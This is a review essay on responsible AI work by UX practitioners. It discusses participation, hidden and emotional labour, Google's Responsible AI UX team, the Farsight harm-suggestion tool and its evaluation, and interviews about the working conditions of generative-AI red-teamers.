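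R2 thought this fell well short of what was needed and said that "Responsible AI is participatory AI". R5 complained that teams tend to arrive with their own definition of failure, check whether that failure has occurred, and leave satisfied. R5 wanted them to work out the definition with users and keep doing so throughout the design process.

Wang and colleagues say that UX practitioners were already putting the experts' hopes for participation into practice by involving prospective users. This seems generous, because the interviews include no example of a participant who could overrule a designer, although the practitioners did bring in outsiders, which is more than many teams do. The literature review by Deng and colleagues found that companies were beginning to work with end users and other outsiders but still struggled to make this engagement meaningful.

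This is harder when a team builds on a finished model, because participants can't change how the model behaves if the team can't. They could still help decide what the product should refuse to discuss, or whether the team should build it at all. R5's proposal would only modestly change a session like U15's. Users would help write the list of 21 items before anyone chose five.

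## What organizations are advised to do, and the evidence for it

Wang, Madaio and colleagues use "hidden work" to mean the responsible AI work that UX practitioners did on top of their official jobs, such as teaching colleagues and adapting guidelines. They compare it to what the sociologist Anselm Strauss called articulation work, the work that makes other work possible. For example, a user test can't safely go ahead until someone decides who will watch for offensive output, even though that decision produces no design or finding.

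Work that managers don't see is easy to cut when time is short. A manager will notice if a screen design is missing, but probably not if the team never discussed whom the design might harm. Practitioners can skip that discussion without hurting their next performance review, and they may seem obstructive if they insist on it.

The work is also emotionally tiring. It involves emotional labor, which means managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job. U8 did this whenever he worded a warning so that nobody felt accused. Wong had already described such labor among designers who raise ethical concerns. Working with AI added further strain because practitioners repeatedly prompted models into producing toxic output and then had to prepare other people to see it.

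### Advice for employers and for researchers

The 2023 paper makes only two suggestions to employers, both tentative. Employers may need to make learning and teaching about responsible AI an explicit part of UX work before they will value it. They could also give UX practitioners UX-specific resources and guidance for raising concerns.

Most of the advice is for other researchers. Wang, Madaio and colleagues ask for guidelines that UX practitioners can fit into their existing workflows, and suggest first studying how practitioners already adapt current guidelines. They also want tools that tie predicted harms to a particular product and its users, since a general list of what language models get wrong does little to help someone designing a health app. They also ask for work on how problems in a pre-trained model carry over into products, who writes blocklists and on what assumptions, and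 how to protect test participants while giving them real control over a design.

The paper also implies some advice for universities. Many UX courses leave out responsible AI, and the field has no established way to run a "bias bounty", a contest that rewards members of the public for finding biased behavior in a system.

The paper does not estimate the costs of these measures, rank them by priority or test any of them. A UX manager with ten spare hours a month could not tell from it whether to use that time for training, a procedure for raising concerns or better preparation for user tests. This is normal for an interview study, but it means the recommendations are unproven ideas to try.

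### Making the work official

Writing responsible AI into UX jobs would at least let people do the work during working hours and get credit for it. In *UX Matters*, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, including Lauren Wilcox, who also co-wrote the 2023 study, make a broader case for involving UX practitioners. The article begins with an imagined hospital, inspired by real events, where an AI system recommends treatments. Some clinicians resist the system because it adds to their workload, while others follow it even when it is wrong. Women are particularly at risk because the system performs worse for them. UX researchers could have learned what clinicians and patients needed, which could have guided the choice of data and evaluation criteria. Designers could have fitted the system to existing routines and discouraged overreliance.

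This is more convincing about routines and overreliance than about the errors that affect women, because a team that builds on a finished model usually can't change the training data. A UX researcher might still find the problem in time to keep the system out of the hospital, but only with some say over the launch. Adding a duty to the researcher's job description doesn't give them that say, and it may not give them time for the work either if the manager doesn't remove another duty.

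Google set up a Responsible AI UX team of designers, engineers, researchers and strategists. Çakmakli (2024) described the team in *Responsible AI at Google Research* and thanked 16 members by name. The team acted as an internal design consultancy and wrote guidebooks and cheat sheets for product teams. It also worked on MakerSuite, a public tool for prototyping with language models. MakerSuite included safety filters and later became Google AI Studio.

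For the members of such a team, responsible AI is no longer hidden work. But designers on ordinary product teams have the same job as before, and consultants may still join a project briefly and then leave, as participants described in the study by Wang, Madaio and colleagues. Çakmakli lists what the team made but doesn't evaluate the results. There is some evidence for the team's *People + AI Guidebook*. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues in which practitioners said the guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. Mahima Pushkarna, who co-wrote that study, was on the Responsible AI UX team, so this was not an independent test.

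The team may no longer exist in that form. In April 2024, three months after the post, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that responsible AI teams would move into Google DeepMind, the company's main AI division (Bloomberg, 2024). PYMNTS's *Google Consolidates AI-Building Teams Across Research and DeepMind* reports that this applied to the teams in Google Research, where the UX team had been, and that other responsibility teams went to a central Trust and Safety group. It is unclear whether the UX specialists stayed together or kept their consulting role. Product teams that depend on a central group for expertise can lose it when the company reorganizes.

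Formal roles seem to have become more common across the industry. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the earlier ones mostly describe individual advocates improvising, while those from 2023 onward more often describe specialized jobs and routine procedures. Yet more than 120 of the 161 report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, especially in design and other user-facing roles. People in those roles often have little job security, so a formal title makes the work visible but does not protect it from cuts.

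The review by Deng and colleagues has less evidence about UX jobs than it appears to. It cites three studies to show that companies now have dedicated responsible AI designers or UX researchers. One of them is the 2023 paper, but its UX participants were doing this work outside their official role. The review also cites that paper as evidence that teams tend to involve users late, after settling the core features, although the paper is about early design. It attributes two other findings to the paper that do not appear there: that UX practitioners turned users' experiences with language models into feedback for engineers, and that they found generative AI more opaque than older classifiers.

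These mistakes concern one of 161 sources, so the finding about low priority still holds. Two other studies support the claim about late involvement, and it is plausible. Deng and colleagues also describe most user involvement as indirect, with UX researchers and other user-facing staff passing on what users think.

Their advice to employers is more specific than the 2023 paper's. They recommend regular training for each role, responsible AI checks within product reviews and launch decisions, dedicated staff, a clear route for escalating concerns and a budget for outside participants. There is a little evidence that official recognition helps. Some companies had started judging employees partly on how well they documented a model's performance over time, which encouraged people to keep documenting it. Practitioners also feared that documentation would become box-ticking, which is a risk with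 any target that is easier to appear to meet than to meet.

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so employers can find plenty of research on what goes wrong but very little on which remedies work.

### Farsight, a tool that suggests harms

The request for tools that connect harms to a context of use did lead to an experiment. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *FARSIGHT*, built and tested a tool that suggests possible harms while someone is writing a prompt. Lauren Wilcox, Michael Terry and Michael Madaio worked on both this study and the 2023 one. (The lead authors, Zijie Wang and Qiaosi Wang, are different people.)

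Farsight runs inside a prompt-writing tool. Each time the user runs a prompt, Farsight converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with those for more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures and harms. The more reports resemble the prompt, the more noticeable Farsight's warning symbol becomes. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with related headlines, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has written. The user can then open a diagram that branches from the prompt to possible uses, from each use to the people it affects, and from those people to harms. Users can edit or delete any of these and add their own.

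When given a prompt that detects toxic text, Farsight sometimes suggested that a human resources department might use the prompt to screen job applicants. One participant who saw this suggestion realized that such a system could undermine a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

The diagram is a sensible response to the request for context, because it makes people imagine a use before they look for harms. The warning symbol is cruder because it shows how closely a prompt resembles problems that journalists have already reported, so a dangerous new idea may not trigger it.

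Before building the full tool, the researchers held design sessions with 10 Google employees who wrote prompts. Three of the four with responsible AI expertise usually thought about harms while prompting, but none of the six without it did. One software engineer admitted using compliance tools such as checklists only when required. These findings support putting the warning inside a tool that people already use.

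Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues then ran an evaluation with 42 other Google employees. Each participant first spent up to 10 minutes listing harms that an email summarizer might cause. They then spent up to 25 minutes finding harms in a toxicity classifier with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version without the diagram, or a written guide that combined existing advice with a list of harm types. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants listed harms for an article summarizer without help.

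After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms unaided than they had at the start. Those who used the lighter version listed 3.00 more, while those who used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The gains from both versions of Farsight are large for such a short exercise. However, the researchers suspected that the guide had tired some participants, three of whom listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards. If so, part of the difference between the groups might disappear once participants had rested.

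The researchers write that the full version was more effective than the lighter one on every measure, but their own averages for this task contradict this. Participants did like the diagram, and those who used it were more likely to start considering people whom a product affects indirectly.

It is also unclear whether the additional harms were worth finding. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. None of the three aids significantly changed the average scores, but the raters agreed too little for the scores to show whether the extra harms were serious or trivial. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's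 reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this at 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about UX practitioners. None of the 10 people in the design sessions had a UX job, and only one of the 42 in the evaluation did. That person was in the written-guide group for the unaided comparison, so both gains came entirely from people in other roles. Half of the 42 were software engineers.

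Before using Farsight, most participants looked for ways the software could fail. Afterward, more of them began by considering who would use the software and how, as UX practitioners in the 2023 study tended to do. Farsight might therefore help UX practitioners mainly by educating their colleagues, which would reduce the hidden teaching work UX practitioners do, but nobody has tested this.

Farsight may also add to the emotional strain. It showed people what could go wrong but not what to do about it, and one participant said this was adding to their anxiety because they couldn't do much to prevent misuse. Another thought people had an "empathy quota" that such warnings might use up. The researchers later added links to safety resources. A third participant said the harms would make them reconsider whether the feature was worth developing. The study measured the harms that people at one company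 listed in a single session, and did not follow up to see whether anyone prevented one.

### Protecting the people who see the output

Wang, Madaio and colleagues compare UX practitioners who see toxic output with content moderators, who review harmful posts and images for online platforms. They cite research by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who found that this work often falls to people with little protection and inadequate pay.

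The comparison with content moderators is only partly fair. The UX practitioners were experienced employees of a large company who saw toxic output in the course of other work, whereas many moderators look at such material all day for a contractor. The interviews also didn't measure distress, and the anxiety practitioners described was mostly about what test participants might see. But employers can overlook the harm to both groups. They may overlook it even more easily among UX practitioners, because a company that doesn't recognize the work is unlikely to limit the hours people spend on it or offer them counseling.

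The paper calls for research on ways to protect test participants but, oddly, doesn't recommend that employers protect the staff who test the model first.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, provide more direct evidence on staff exposed to harmful content. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it, including engineers, a product manager and university researchers, but no UX practitioners. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company gave some guidance in meetings, but employees were responsible for their own mental health. The strain was worst for those who worked with images and video, particularly when they had to label graphic or pornographic material.

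This work often fell to people with little power. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In another project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. A woman at an e-commerce company said that managers had gradually shifted the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. She said that a male colleague had reported that the material affected his sex life, and that managers saw women as less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but it suggests that a company can respond to distress by passing the work to someone else.

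One team, which was building a therapy chatbot, gave its test participants better support. When a participant showed signs of distress, the team offered a face-to-face conversation and arranged for a counselor to follow up. The team already worked with counseling institutions, which probably made this easier to arrange than it would be for other teams. The interviewee called the support a duty, because the participants were helping to test the system. The same argument applies to employees who test systems.

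Ren and colleagues also found that companies usually brought in red teams late. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after the software was complete, and in four cases it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding was expensive and unwelcome. When testers of one weather-prediction system paused the sensors connected to it, their leaders ordered them to stop the attacks. The woman at the e-commerce company said it did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". A company with that attitude has little reason to pay for earlier testing unless regulators or customers demand it.

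Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and combining it with user research, which few of the red teams did. When asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague and varied answers. UX practitioners could help identify these people because they already study who uses a product and how. Involving them in testing would also expose more of them to harmful output, so a company that follows this advice should arrange counseling and limits on exposure before the testing begins.
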